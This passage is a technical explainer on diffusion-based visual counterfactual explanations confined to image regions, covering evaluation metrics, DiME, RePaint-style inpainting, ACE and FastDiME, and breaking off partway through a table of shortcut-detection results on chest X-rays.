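# Diffusion counterfactuals confined to a region of the image

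## Counterfactual images, diffusion models and inpainting

A visual counterfactual explanation is a copy of an image, edited so that an image classifier's prediction changes. The classifier is a trained network that sorts images into fixed classes, such as bird species, and the edit is meant to show a person which features the prediction depends on. Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, have become the usual tool for making these edits. A smaller group of methods restricts the edit to one region of the image and leaves every pixel outside it unchanged.

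Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint*, use a photograph of a jay to illustrate why edits are confined to a region. The photograph is the factual image, which the classifier labels correctly, and the target class is the bulbul, another songbird. A method without a region limit turns the photograph into a counterfactual, a realistic picture that the classifier labels a bulbul. But the method changes the bird's head, its feathers, the texture of the branch and even the copyright caption all at once. Any of these changes, alone or in combination, may have moved the prediction, and nobody can tell which by looking at the result. Sobieski and colleagues then make two more edits, one confined to the head and one to the body. The classifier labels both results bulbuls, and the branch and caption cannot have contributed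 to either because they were outside the edited regions.

### What the edit has to achieve, and how to score it

*Cycle-Consistent Counterfactuals by Latent Transformations* (Khorram and Li, 2022) lists five requirements for a counterfactual image. The classifier must assign the edited image to the target class (validity). The image should stay close to the original (proximity), change few of its features (sparsity), and look like a plausible image of the kind the classifier trained on (realism). It should also be quick to generate (speed), because a person debugging a classifier will look at many examples. *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2022) adds that a human must be able to understand the change.

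This last demand separates a counterfactual from an adversarial example, which is an image with noise added so that the classifier gets it wrong while a person still recognises the same object. Attackers usually compute the noise from the classifier's gradient, which gives, for each pixel, how a class's score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter or darker. The search for a counterfactual uses much the same mathematics, because it also seeks a limited change that raises the score of a target class. An adversarial example therefore meets the requirement of validity, often with a tiny change, but it explains nothing, because a jay altered this way would be labelled "bulbul" without gaining any features of a bulbul.

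Researchers score the requirements with a handful of numbers. The flip rate is the share of edited images that the classifier assigns to the target class. For realism the standard measure is FID, the Fréchet Inception distance. It passes a set of real images ($r$) and a set of generated ones ($g$) through a pretrained network and compares the means $\mu$ and covariances $\Sigma$ of the resulting features:

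$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

A lower FID is better, but the measure gives counterfactuals an unfair advantage because an edited image shares most of its pixels with its original. A method that changed nothing would score zero. Split FID (sFID) removes this overlap. *MaskDiME* (Guo, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) describes splitting the dataset randomly into two halves, making counterfactuals from one half, comparing them with the unedited images in the other, and averaging over ten repetitions. For one set of edited faces, the paper lists an FID of 3.17 and an sFID of 4.89. Some of that gap probably comes from the smaller samples used for sFID, because FID rises when there are fewer images.

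S3 measures how similar the counterfactual is to the factual image. SimSiam, a network trained without labels, turns both images into feature vectors, and S3 is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way. Studies of faces also count changed attributes, such as age or hair colour, with measures called MNAC and CD.

COUT, for counterfactual transition, is a measure of sparsity that Khorram and Li introduced. Take the factual image and overwrite its pixels with those of the counterfactual in $T$ batches, the most-changed pixels first. After each batch, record the classifier's output for the original class $c$ and for the target class $c'$. With $x^{(0)}$ the factual image, $x^{(T)}$ the counterfactual and $f_k$ the output for class $k$, the area under each curve and the final score are

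$$\mathrm{AUPC}_k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \frac{1}{2}\left(f_k(x^{(t)}) + f_k(x^{(t+1)})\right), \qquad \mathrm{COUT} = \mathrm{AUPC}_{c'} - \mathrm{AUPC}_c$$

averaged over all images. The score runs from −1 to 1. If the prediction jumps from $c$ to $c'$ with full confidence after a tenth of the pixels, the areas are 0.9 and 0.1 and COUT is 0.8; a jump at the halfway mark gives zero. *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) uses the same difference of areas. The appendix of Sobieski and colleagues has a minus where the plus stands inside the sum, which is almost certainly a misprint. With a minus the intermediate terms cancel, only the first and last images count, and every successful flip would get a negative score, whereas the same paper reports scores as high as 0.92.

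Confining an edit to a region raises COUT by construction. If the region covers a tenth of the image, the overwriting is complete after the first tenth of the sequence, because the pixels outside the region have not changed. The classifier's output then stays at its final value for the remaining nine tenths, so a confident flip scores about 0.8 or more whatever the new content looks like. In any comparison of masked and unmasked methods, a high COUT for the masked one therefore partly reflects the size of the mask.

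Khorram and Li also scored a standard adversarial attack on these measures, using MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing). The attack flipped the classifier in 99.8% and 100% of cases. Its FID was 203 and 140, much worse than the 23 and 62 for their own counterfactuals and the 8 and 16 for real images of the target class. Its COUT was 0.47 and 0.25, better than two older explanation methods that both scored below zero. So neither a high flip rate nor a positive COUT rules out an adversarial change. This attack was detectable by FID, but it changed the average pixel on the digits about three times as much as their counterfactuals did, and fainter noise would be harder to detect with FID.

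### Regions before diffusion

The idea of limiting an explanation to part of the image is older than diffusion models. *Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (Goyal et al., 2019) searched for patches in an image of the target class that could replace patches of the factual image. Khorram and Li point out that such swaps leave irregular edges, which push the image away from the classifier's training data. *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* (Chang et al., 2019) filled regions with a generative model to find which ones the prediction depends on. STEEX (Jacob et al., 2022) lets the user choose semantic regions to edit. ExplainGAN, another early method, trained a network to draw the mask together with the generator that filled it. When Khorram and Li reimplemented it, they found that its edits were sometimes adversarial where mask generation failed, an early sign that a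 mask alone does not prevent adversarial edits.

### How a diffusion model makes an image

A diffusion model rests on two processes. The forward process adds Gaussian noise to an image $x$ over many steps, and a single formula gives the result after any number $t$ of them:

$$z_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\, x + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\, \epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

The factor $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as $t$ grows, so the last $z_T$ is practically pure noise. In the reverse process a neural network takes the noisy image $z_t$ and the step number and outputs a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\Sigma$, from which the sampler draws a slightly cleaner image:

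$$z_{t-1} \sim \mathcal{N}\left(\mu(z_t), \Sigma(z_t)\right)$$

Repeating this from $z_T$ down to $z_0$ produces a new image. To edit the factual image instead, one adds noise to it up to an intermediate step $\tau$ and denoises from there, which preserves the coarse layout but regenerates the details.

Nothing so far steers the result towards a class. Classifier guidance does this by shifting the mean of every reverse step. Bayes' theorem supplies the reason. The direction that makes a noisy image more typical of class $y$ is the sum of two gradients, that of $\log p(z_t)$, which the diffusion model already approximates, and that of $\log p(y \mid z_t)$, which a classifier can provide. Let $L$ be a loss that falls as the classifier's probability for the target class rises, and let $g_t$ be its gradient at $z_t$. With $\mu_t$ and $\Sigma_t$ short for the mean and variance that the network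 outputs at this step, the guided step is

$$z_{t-1} \sim \mathcal{N}\left(\mu_t - \Sigma_t\, g_t,\ \Sigma_t\right)$$

The original form of this method requires a classifier trained on noisy images. This is unsuitable for explaining a given classifier that was trained only on clean photographs, because retraining it would produce a different classifier that might behave differently. However, the given classifier's gradient at $z_t$ is not useful either, because it was never trained on inputs like $z_t$.

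Jeanneret and colleagues found that guidance works best when its gradients come from an image that is both noise-free and up to date with the edit. They tried to flip a binary attribute in a small validation set of faces. Noising and denoising without guidance flipped 8.6% of the images. Guidance flipped 19.7% with gradients from the noisy intermediate images and 97.9% with gradients from clean versions of them. It flipped 70.0% when every step used the gradient of the unedited image, which is clean but doesn't reflect the changes already made.

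The cheap way to obtain such an image is the clean-image estimate, also known as Tweedie's formula. It solves the forward equation for $x$ and puts the network's own prediction of the noise, $\epsilon_\theta(z_t)$, in the place of the unknown $\epsilon$:

$$\hat{x}_0 = \frac{z_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

Estimating the clean image takes one pass through the network. The estimate is the average of all the clean images that could have produced $z_t$. Early in sampling, these images differ a good deal, and their average is a blur unlike any photograph in the training set. As sampling goes on, they come to differ very little, so the estimate becomes sharp and the classifier's gradient improves.

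### DiME, the unmasked starting point

DiME, by Jeanneret and colleagues, uses no mask and was, by their account, the first method to make counterfactuals with a diffusion model. It noises the factual image to step $\tau = 60$ of a 200-step schedule. At every step on the way back, it runs the complete denoising process from the current noisy image to a clean one, which takes a lot of computation. It then passes the clean image to the classifier and computes a loss. The loss combines a classification term with two terms that penalise distance from the factual image, one in the features of a pretrained network and one in raw pixels.

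Computing an exact gradient would require backpropagating through the whole chain of denoising steps, which takes too much memory. DiME instead uses the forward formula $z_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_t + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$ and treats the noise as fixed, so the gradient with respect to the noisy image $z_t$ is the gradient with respect to the clean image $x_t$ divided by $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$. This is an approximation, but it evidently works on faces. If the finished edit fails to flip the classifier's prediction, DiME starts again with a larger weight on the classification term, trying 8, then 10, then 15.

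On CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits with labelled attributes, DiME flipped "smile" in 97.6% of cases and "young" in 98.9%. Its FID for smile was 3.17. DiVE, an older method without diffusion, scored 36.8 when Jeanneret and colleagues re-ran it with 100 optimisation steps to raise its flip rate to a comparable 92.0%. Guo and colleagues list STEEX at 10.2. But DiME's nested denoising is slow, because each guided step triggers a chain almost as long as the steps that remain. For 60 steps, the sum 60 + 59 + … + 1 is 1,830, and Jeanneret and colleagues put the total at about 1,800 passes through the diffusion model for a single explanation. The number of passes grows with the square of the number of steps, and a failed attempt adds another full run.

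Using the one-step estimate makes the amount of computation linear but worsens the results. When Guo and colleagues replaced DiME's nested denoising with the clean-image estimate and changed nothing else, the flip rate for smile fell from 97.2% to 55.2% and FID rose from 3.17 to 95.76. Later methods have had to recover that quality by other means, mainly stronger guidance and masks. Guo and colleagues' own method does so and runs more than 30 times faster than DiME on the same graphics card. *CounterFlow* (2026) reduces the computation further. It learns a velocity field that carries an image from its own class to another, and integrating that field once produces the counterfactual. On MNIST, 99.6% of its edits reached the target class, but it was compared with other methods only on MNIST and CIFAR-10, whose images are tiny.

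DiME also does badly on images other than faces. Guo and colleagues reproduce a comparison on ImageNet, a collection of about a million photographs of everyday objects and animals, in which DiME flipped the classifier's decision on 0.0% of images for all three pairs of animals. Sobieski and colleagues ran DiME while testing a competing method, so DiME's developers might have tuned it better, but a result of zero on every pair is hard to explain by tuning alone.

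In observations relevant to masking, Jeanneret and colleagues found that DiME slightly changed the shapes of hands and pendants in edited portraits, though neither has anything to do with a smile. The diffusion model had regenerated the whole picture and could not reproduce unusual objects exactly, so part of the difference between the factual image and the counterfactual comes from the generator's limits and gives no information about the classifier. DiME's distance terms reduce such changes but don't prevent them.

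A face-recognition network still matched the person in 95.3% of cases after a "young" edit, compared with 98.3% after a "smile" edit. Jeanneret and colleagues suspect that this is because a smile sits around the mouth, where the classifier's gradients are concentrated, while signs of age are scattered over the entire face. They did not test this hypothesis on other attributes. If they are right, edits confined to a small region suit some classes far better than others.

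### Filling a region and keeping the rest

Inpainting is the task of adding new content to part of an image so that it fits with what surrounds it. In terms of probability, an inpainting method draws a sample from all plausible images that agree with the given one outside the region. Let $M$ be the mask, with ones where the edit may happen and zeros elsewhere, let $x^*$ be the factual image, and let $\odot$ stand for pixel-by-pixel multiplication. A region-constrained counterfactual, as Sobieski and colleagues define it, is then a sample from

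$$p\left(x \ \middle|\ \arg\max_{y'} f(y' \mid x) = y,\ \ (1-M)\odot x = (1-M)\odot x^*\right)$$

The condition on the right is ordinary inpainting, and the one on the left requires the classifier $f$ to predict the target class $y$. A method can enforce the inpainting condition exactly by copying pixels, but it can only push towards the classifier condition with guidance and then check whether the prediction flipped.

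Lugmayr, Danelljan and colleagues (2022), in *RePaint*, showed how to inpaint with a diffusion model that has never trained for the task. At each reverse step their method makes two versions of the next image. One comes from the network as usual. The other is the given image with fresh noise added up to the same level, which the forward formula supplies directly. The method then pastes the two together like a collage:

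$$z_{t-1} = M \odot z_{t-1}^{\text{generated}} + (1-M) \odot z_{t-1}^{\text{known}}$$

(In the original paper, $m$ marks the unknown pixels in the text but the known ones in the formula. The version above follows Guo and colleagues.) Both halves carry the same amount of noise, so the network receives the kind of input it was trained on, and at the next step it can adapt the infill to the surroundings. At the last step the added noise is zero, so the pixels outside the region, including any pendants and captions, are exact copies of the original image. The mask is used only for pasting, so it can have any shape and the network needs no retraining.

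The weakness of this method is that the generated region may not fit the known region. In an example from Lugmayr and colleagues, plain collage filled a gap in a picture of a dog with fur that matched the coat but made no sense as part of a dog. They attribute this to sampling the known region afresh at each step without regard to what the network has just generated, so that every paste disrupts the match again. The network can also correct less of the mismatch as the noise decreases. They therefore resample, adding noise to the pasted image to return it to an earlier step, denoising it again, and repeating the process so that the network has several chances to fit the infill to its surroundings. The benefit levels off at about ten repetitions.

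Resampling brings the amount of computation back to the same order of magnitude as DiME's. When Sobieski and colleagues added classifier guidance to RePaint for a comparison, each explanation took 2,410 forward passes through the denoising network. Their method takes 100 because it uses a Schrödinger bridge, which generates the complete image from the masked one instead of from pure noise.

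## ACE, which inpaints the area changed by a first edit

RePaint needs a mask but doesn't provide a way to choose one. *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2023) introduces ACE, which derives the mask from an initial edit. ACE first changes the image without a mask until the classifier's prediction flips. It then marks the places where the pixels changed most, keeps the edit there and restores the original everywhere else. The same researchers had developed DiME a year earlier, and ACE was one of the first diffusion methods with a separate localization stage.

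### The first edit

ACE runs an adversarial attack, but with a diffusion model between the image and the classifier. Let $F_\tau$ be a filter that adds noise to an image up to step $\tau$ and then removes it again. With $x$ the factual image and $y$ the target class, the attack looks for the image $x'$ that minimises

$$L_{\text{class}}\left(F_\tau(x'),\, y\right) + \lambda_d\, d(x', x)$$

The first term is the classification loss, and the second penalises distance from the factual image with weight $\lambda_d$. The classifier receives only the filtered image, and the denoising removes fine noise, so adding such noise helps the attack little. The attack has to make changes that remain after filtering, and these are more likely to be features a person can recognise.

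The attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard method that moves every pixel by a small fixed amount in the direction given by the sign of its gradient. ACE makes 50 such updates and does not limit their total size. Two other attacks also worked but needed twice as many updates.

Unlike DiME, ACE backpropagates through all the denoising steps. This fits in memory because its filter uses only five steps, from a schedule shortened to 50 for CelebA and 25 for CelebA-HQ, a set of higher-resolution faces. Jeanneret and colleagues chose $\tau$ so that the filtered image still looked like the input and kept its predicted class. ACE never starts from pure noise, so for street scenes they trained a lighter diffusion model on only a quarter of the noise schedule.

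ACE has two versions, which differ in the distance $d$. The $\ell_1$ version adds up the absolute pixel differences and tends to produce small, concentrated edits. The $\ell_2$ version uses the Euclidean distance and produces broader ones.

ACE's developers count about 500 diffusion iterations per explanation and say it is 3.6 times faster than DiME. *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (2026) found no such advantage, with both methods producing about 0.02 counterfactuals per second on synthetic images and about 0.01 on faces. The iteration count probably understates the work of backpropagating through those iterations. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) reports a slightly higher speed for ACE, 0.03 counterfactuals per second on one A100 graphics card, or roughly half a minute per image. According to Guo and colleagues, ACE also needs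 about ten times as much graphics memory as MaskDiME.

### From pixel differences to a mask

Like DiME, the filter regenerates the whole image, so an edit meant to add or remove a smile could also change the hair. Jeanneret and colleagues assumed that hairstyle is irrelevant to a smile and added a refinement stage to undo such changes.

The refinement starts by computing a mask. For each pixel, ACE takes the absolute difference between the first edit and the factual image and sums it over the three colour channels, which gives a greyscale map $D$. The mask $M$ is then

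$$M = \left[\ \mathrm{dilate}_{15}\left(\frac{D}{\max D}\right) > u\ \right]$$

Dividing by the maximum puts the values between 0 and 1. Dilation replaces each value with the highest one in a 15-by-15 square around it, which closes gaps and gives the region a margin. Pixels above the threshold $u$ get a one and all others a zero. The threshold is 0.15 for CelebA and ImageNet and as low as 0.05 for some other datasets. The margin is large relative to small images. In a 128-by-128-pixel CelebA portrait, one strongly changed pixel puts a square of 225 pixels in the region, or 1.4% of the picture.

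ACE then adds noise to the first edit up to step $\tau$ and denoises it again. Before every denoising step it makes a collage of the noisy edit $z_t$ and the factual image with the same amount of noise, $z_t^{\text{known}}$:

$$z_t' = M \odot z_t + (1-M) \odot z_t^{\text{known}}, \qquad z_{t-1} \sim \mathcal{N}\left(\mu(z_t'),\ \Sigma(z_t')\right)$$

The result should match the factual image outside the mask and closely resemble the first edit inside it. Each collage is followed by a denoising step that can alter pixels outside the mask, so an exact match requires pasting the original pixels back once more at the end.

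ACE's refinement stage is a reduced form of RePaint. RePaint starts from pure noise, which here would erase the first edit. Lugmayr and colleagues considered starting from an intermediate step but rejected it because ordinary inpainting has no image of the missing content to start from. ACE can start there because the first edit provides that image. ACE also leaves out the resampling loop, presumably because an infill that began as the same photograph already fits its surroundings fairly well. The refinement doesn't use the classifier, unlike the guided version of RePaint that Sobieski and colleagues tested, so nothing in this stage keeps the prediction flipped.

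### What the refinement changes

Jeanneret and colleagues tested the refinement on CelebA by comparing the first edit, as the attack produced it, with three refined versions. Two were made by passing it through the diffusion model again without a mask, one with the shortened schedule and the other with all the steps. The third was complete ACE, with the mask and the shortened schedule. The table includes the number of changed attributes (MNAC) and CD, which measures how far those changes depart from the correlations between attributes in the training data. Lower is better for every column except the flip rate.

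| Target | Version | FID | sFID | MNAC | CD | Flip rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smile | First edit | 1.87 | 4.63 | 3.48 | 3.05 | 99.82 |
| Smile | Denoised again, short schedule | 8.31 | 10.30 | 3.43 | 1.68 | 99.97 |
| Smile | Denoised again, all steps | 2.64 | 4.61 | 3.16 | 1.56 | 93.37 |
| Smile | Complete ACE | 1.27 | 3.97 | 2.94 | 1.73 | 99.86 |
| Age | First edit | 3.93 | 6.71 | 3.76 | 3.17 | 99.55 |
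| Age | Denoised again, short schedule | 7.10 | 9.09 | 3.13 | 2.66 | 99.77 |
| Age | Denoised again, all steps | 4.23 | 6.20 | 3.53 | 3.04 | 93.50 |
| Age | Complete ACE | 2.08 | 4.62 | 2.94 | 2.82 | 99.35 |

Comparing complete ACE with a version that has the same short schedule but no mask isolates the mask's effect. For smile, the mask lowers sFID from 10.30 to 3.97 and lowers the flip rate by 0.1 percentage points. For age, it halves sFID and lowers the flip rate by 0.4 points. The improvement in CD comes from denoising the edit a second time, and the mask slightly reduces that improvement.

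The counterfactuals look more realistic partly because the pixels outside the mask come from a real photograph, however good or bad the infill is. Jeanneret and colleagues introduced sFID because they believed that such untouched pixels would dominate FID, and their results support this. In the age experiment, the first edit has a better FID than the version denoised with all steps, but a worse sFID. When changing age on CelebA-HQ, the $\ell_2$ version of ACE has a better FID than DiME (16.4 against 18.7) but a slightly worse sFID (28.2 against 27.8). Copying most of a real photograph still improves a method's sFID, however.

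On CelebA-HQ, the refinement made the edited face less similar to the original, although its developers describe it as bringing the first edit closer to the input. Cosine similarity, measured with a face-recognition network, fell from 0.920 to 0.894 for smile and from 0.830 to 0.774 for age. S3, the SimSiam measure, also fell. This is likely because the attack changes many pixels slightly, which hardly affects these networks, while the refinement regenerates the features inside the mask and makes the intended change more pronounced. On CelebA, the differences in face similarity were too small to matter.

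The flip rates in the table may be too high. Guo and colleagues list 97.6% for smile and 77.5% for age for the versions of ACE with the same FIDs. The main CelebA results in the ACE paper include no flip rates, so the lower figures probably come from a later rerun. For age, the lower figure is more than 20 points below the one in the table, a far larger difference than any reduction in flip rate the table shows from the refinement.

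The refinement also makes repeated edits of one image more alike. Running a diffusion method several times with different noise can yield different counterfactuals, which may reveal more than one feature that the classifier uses. Jeanneret and colleagues measured this variety as the average perceptual distance between pairs of counterfactuals. They left out the RePaint stage for a fair comparison and got 0.110 for ACE and 0.213 for DiME. Guo and colleagues ran the $\ell_1$ version five times per image and got 0.017, with 0.214 for DiME. The two DiME figures nearly match, so the mask probably accounts for most of ACE's drop from 0.110 to 0.017. Some of the lost variety was in backgrounds, where it doesn't help explain the classifier, but a user who reruns ACE will still get nearly the same picture each time.

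### Trying the edits on real faces

If a counterfactual shows what a classifier responds to, making the same change in front of a camera should also change the prediction. Jeanneret and colleagues tested this with the age and smile classifiers for CelebA-HQ. Many of the edits from young to old added a frown, so they photographed one person before and after frowning in the same scene, and the prediction changed from young to old. The smile edits had raised the cheekbones and reddened the cheeks. The smile classifier labelled an unsmiling person with high cheekbones as smiling, and red make-up on the cheeks increased its confidence.

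Although there are very few of these tests, they are stronger evidence than any of the scores above, because a real photograph contains no artefacts from a generator. The frown and the make-up were changes to the same face, so little else can explain their effect. The cheekbone test used a different person's face, and something else about that face may have produced the label. The tests show that ACE can lead a person to a real weakness in a classifier, but not how often its edits would have the same effect in real photographs.

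### Where the pixel-difference mask fails

ACE's mask marks the pixels that the first edit changed strongly, with no separate information about which pixels matter to the classifier. If the attack puts a large artefact in the hair, the mask covers that area and the refinement keeps the artefact, perhaps in a more realistic form. In street scenes, where the classifier predicts whether a car should drive on or slow down, ACE flipped predictions by adding the colours of traffic lights to buildings. A user cannot tell from the mask whether such a patch exposes a real flaw in the classifier or is a semi-hidden attack. *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* reports a "non-adversarial flip rate" for ACE of only 11.5 for hair colour in portraits and 0.0 on synthetic squares.

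Weak changes spread over a large area have the opposite problem, because the mask can leave them out. Suppose the strongest change in a smile edit, at the mouth, adds up to 200 brightness levels over the three channels. With a threshold of 0.15, other pixels need a total change of more than 30 to enter the mask. If the attack also darkened the whole picture by 9 levels per channel, the total is only 27, and ACE restores the original brightness everywhere except around the mouth. If the prediction stays flipped, the user gets no sign that brightness contributed to the first edit. This happens only when a stronger local change accompanies the diffuse one, because the threshold is relative to the largest change. If the darkening had been the only change, every pixel would have had a value of 1 after the division, and the mask would have covered the entire image.

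The mask also stays fixed throughout the refinement. Guo and colleagues argue that a fixed mask works poorly for changes of shape, such as a new facial expression, because the relevant area moves as the edit develops.

ACE does much worse on ImageNet than on faces. For zebra and sorrel (a chestnut horse), its developers report that the $\ell_1$ version flipped 47.0% of images and the $\ell_2$ version 81.0%. Later papers repeat these figures beside their own, and Sobieski and colleagues report 94.7% to 99.7% for their method. ACE flipped more images for cheetahs and cougars (77.0% and 95.0%) and for two breeds of cat (85.0% and 97.0%).

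ACE's edits for zebra and sorrel were not sparse either. The $\ell_2$ version has a COUT of −0.25. Even if every failed edit scored the minimum of −1, the successful ones would still average slightly below zero, so either they covered much of the image or the classifier predicted the target class with little confidence. Some edits from zebra to sorrel added a stable-like background as well as a brown coat. Jeanneret and colleagues conclude that the ImageNet classifier relies on context, and that choosing a target class without considering context is unsound.

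### From classes to numbers

Ha and Bender (2025), in *Diffusion Counterfactuals for Image Regressors*, adapted ACE to networks that predict a number, such as a person's age, instead of a class. The user picks a reference value, for example 80 years, because there is no class boundary to cross. The attack then reduces the squared difference between the prediction and that value until the two are close. They kept the mask and the refinement but dropped the distance term because it prevented the prediction from moving far enough.

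They compared this version with a second method of their own, which edits a compressed representation of the image and uses no mask. On synthetic pictures of a red square, where the network had to predict the intensity of the red, the adapted ACE changed the background less than half as much as the second method did. On portraits, the adapted ACE mainly changed the texture of the skin, adding or smoothing wrinkles. It made small changes even when the reference age matched the predicted age, because the refinement still runs in that case.

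Ha and Bender tested whether the edits also worked on another network by training a second age regressor and measuring how much its predictions for the edited faces differed from those of the first. The average difference was 0.260 for the adapted ACE and 0.184 for the unmasked method, which suggests that more of the masked edits worked only on the regressor they targeted.

The unmasked method also found a shortcut, often adding glasses to young faces to raise the regressor's predicted age. Ha and Bender checked this by painting glasses onto other portraits with a separate image editor, and the predicted age rose by seven years on average. Adding glasses changes many pixels, but a person understands the change immediately. Ha and Bender warn that a preference for small pixel changes can keep a method from finding such intuitive edits.

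## FastDiME, which masks edits to remove known shortcuts

Ha and Bender tested whether glasses were a shortcut by painting them onto portraits. The same test is harder in medical imaging, where the suspected shortcut may be a pacemaker in a chest X-ray. Many patients with a pacemaker have heart disease, so a classifier can score well at detecting heart disease by recognising the device. *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (Weng, Pegios and colleagues, 2023) introduced FastDiME, which removes such a feature from an image or adds it to test whether the classifier's diagnosis changes.

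The test involves two classifiers. A shortcut classifier, trained to tell images with a pacemaker from images without one, guides the diffusion model. The diagnostic classifier, which is suspected of relying on the shortcut, only receives the original and edited images afterwards. The edited image is a counterfactual for the shortcut classifier, with "no pacemaker" as its target class. Because the edit doesn't use the diagnostic classifier's gradients, it is unlikely to be an adversarial attack on that classifier. FastDiME also works as an ordinary explanation method if the classifier to be explained guides the edit.

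### One estimate per step

FastDiME uses the same 60 guided steps on faces as DiME, but it replaces the nested denoising in each step with a single estimate of the clean image, so computation grows only linearly with the number of steps.

Weng and colleagues argue that using the estimate also makes the guidance steadier. DiME's inner loop draws one random clean image at every step, which makes its gradient noisy, while the estimate is the average of all the images the loop could have drawn. In a two-dimensional toy example, averaged over 100 runs, FastDiME approached the target class faster than DiME. The argument is incomplete because a classifier is not linear, so its gradient at the average image differs from the average of its gradients at the individual images. The early estimates are also blurred, but Weng and colleagues expect this to do little harm because local shortcuts are less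 sensitive to blur.

FastDiME saves further time by using the gradient at the estimate in place of the gradient at the noisy image, which avoids backpropagating through the denoising network. For five portraits, FastDiME without its mask took 10.6 seconds. GMD, a guided diffusion method that does backpropagate through the network, took 31.4 seconds and used more than twice the memory.

For 1,000 portraits, DiME took 12 hours and 10 minutes, while FastDiME took 46 minutes with the mask and 36 without it. The paper's advertised 20-fold speed-up therefore applies to the unmasked version, and the masked one is about 16 times faster than DiME. Guo and colleagues measured a speed-up of about 13-fold on another graphics card.

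The two groups disagree about how much the one-step estimate reduces quality. Guo and colleagues' version of DiME, which uses the estimate, flipped only 55.2% of smiles. Weng and colleagues report 99.8% for FastDiME without a mask, on 4,000 portraits from the same dataset. The two methods are nearly identical as described, so the gap probably comes from an implementation detail.

### A mask that changes during sampling

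FastDiME makes its mask much as ACE does, from pixel differences, but does so while the edit is still under way. At step $t$ it thresholds and dilates the differences between the clean-image estimate $\hat{x}_0^{(t)}$ and the factual image $x$, which gives the mask $M_t$. With this mask it makes RePaint's collage of the noisy images and also pastes the original into the estimate:

$$\hat{x}_0' = M_t \odot \hat{x}_0^{(t)} + (1-M_t)\odot x$$

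The guiding classifier therefore receives an image whose only changes lie inside the region.

FastDiME starts applying the mask halfway through sampling, at step 30 of 60 for faces. Before that, the estimate differs from the factual image wherever blur has removed detail, so a mask computed from those differences would mark the wrong places. In a test on smiles with a 5-pixel dilation, FID (lower is better) was 8.19 with this delay, 10.27 with no mask, and 11.49 with the mask on from the start.

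From then on, FastDiME recomputes the mask at every step, so the region can change. It probably can't move far, because each paste restores the original pixels outside the region, and those pixels would have to change substantially in a single step to enter the next mask. Dilation adds a margin, which leaves the region some room to grow at its edges.

Two variants run the sampling twice and keep the mask fixed during the second run. FastDiME-2 makes a complete edit without a mask, computes a mask from the result, and repeats the edit with that mask applied from the first step. FastDiME-2+ does the same but uses the changing mask in its first run. Both resemble ACE's two stages, but in these variants the classifier also guides the second stage. On the full set of CelebA smiles, FID was 4.18 for FastDiME, 3.33 for FastDiME-2 and 3.24 for FastDiME-2+. All three scores are slightly worse than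 DiME's 3.17, but the three methods preserve the person's identity better.

These edits depend heavily on guidance during the masked stage. When Weng and colleagues instead added ACE's RePaint stage to unmasked FastDiME, the flip rate fell from 99.8% to 64.0% for smile and from 99.7% to 54.0% for age. That stage hardly lowers the flip rate of ACE's own edits, probably because ACE's attack, unlike FastDiME, already passes every candidate through a similar denoising filter.

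The region is not especially small. FastDiME's smile edits have a COUT of 0.445, lower than DiME's 0.526, although a mask should raise this score. Given the edited faces' average target-class probability of about 0.90, this COUT implies that the region covers at least 18% of the portrait on average, unless small changes remain outside it. On chest X-rays, the mask reduced the pixel distance from the factual image by only 17%. Reducing the dilation from 21 pixels to 11 cut that distance by a further 22% and barely changed the shortcut classifier's response, so the standard setting is wider than necessary.

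### The shortcut experiments

Weng and colleagues tested whether the method detects shortcuts that they had planted themselves. They used four datasets, each with a label to predict and a feature that could serve as a shortcut:

- In CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, the label was cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) and the shortcut a pacemaker.
- In the NIH chest X-rays, the label was pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) and the shortcut a chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat it.
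- In ISIC 2018, a set of skin photographs, the label was malignancy and the shortcut the ruler markings beside the lesion.
- In CelebA, the label was age and the shortcut a smile.

For each dataset, they made three training sets, in which 100%, 75% or 50% of the images with the label also had the shortcut. The 50% set is balanced, so the shortcut gives no information about the label. The medical training sets were small, from 814 skin photographs to 2,771 NIH X-rays, while those for CelebA contained 10,000 images. They trained a ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on each set.

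They then took a balanced test set and used FastDiME to reverse the shortcut in every image, removing it where it was present and adding it where it was absent. With $f$ the diagnostic classifier's confidence and $x_i^c$ the edited version of image $x_i$, they computed two averages:

$$\mathrm{MAD} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left|f(x_i) - f(x_i^c)\right|, \qquad \mathrm{MD} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left(f(x_i) - f(x_i^c)\right)$$

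MAD is the average size of the change in either direction. MD keeps the sign and is calculated separately for images with the shortcut and images without it. If a classifier uses the shortcut, its confidence should fall when the shortcut is removed and rise when it is added. For images that started without the shortcut, the table reverses the sign of MD to show the change as a rise. AUROC is the probability that the classifier ranks a random positive image above a random negative one. The table gives it for test images with the same bias as the training set and for balanced test images.

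| Label and shortcut | Training images with label that have shortcut | AUROC, same bias | AUROC, balanced | MAD | Drop after removal | Rise after adding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiomegaly, pacemaker | 100% | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| | 75% | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| | 50% | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.12 | −0.01 | 0.02 |
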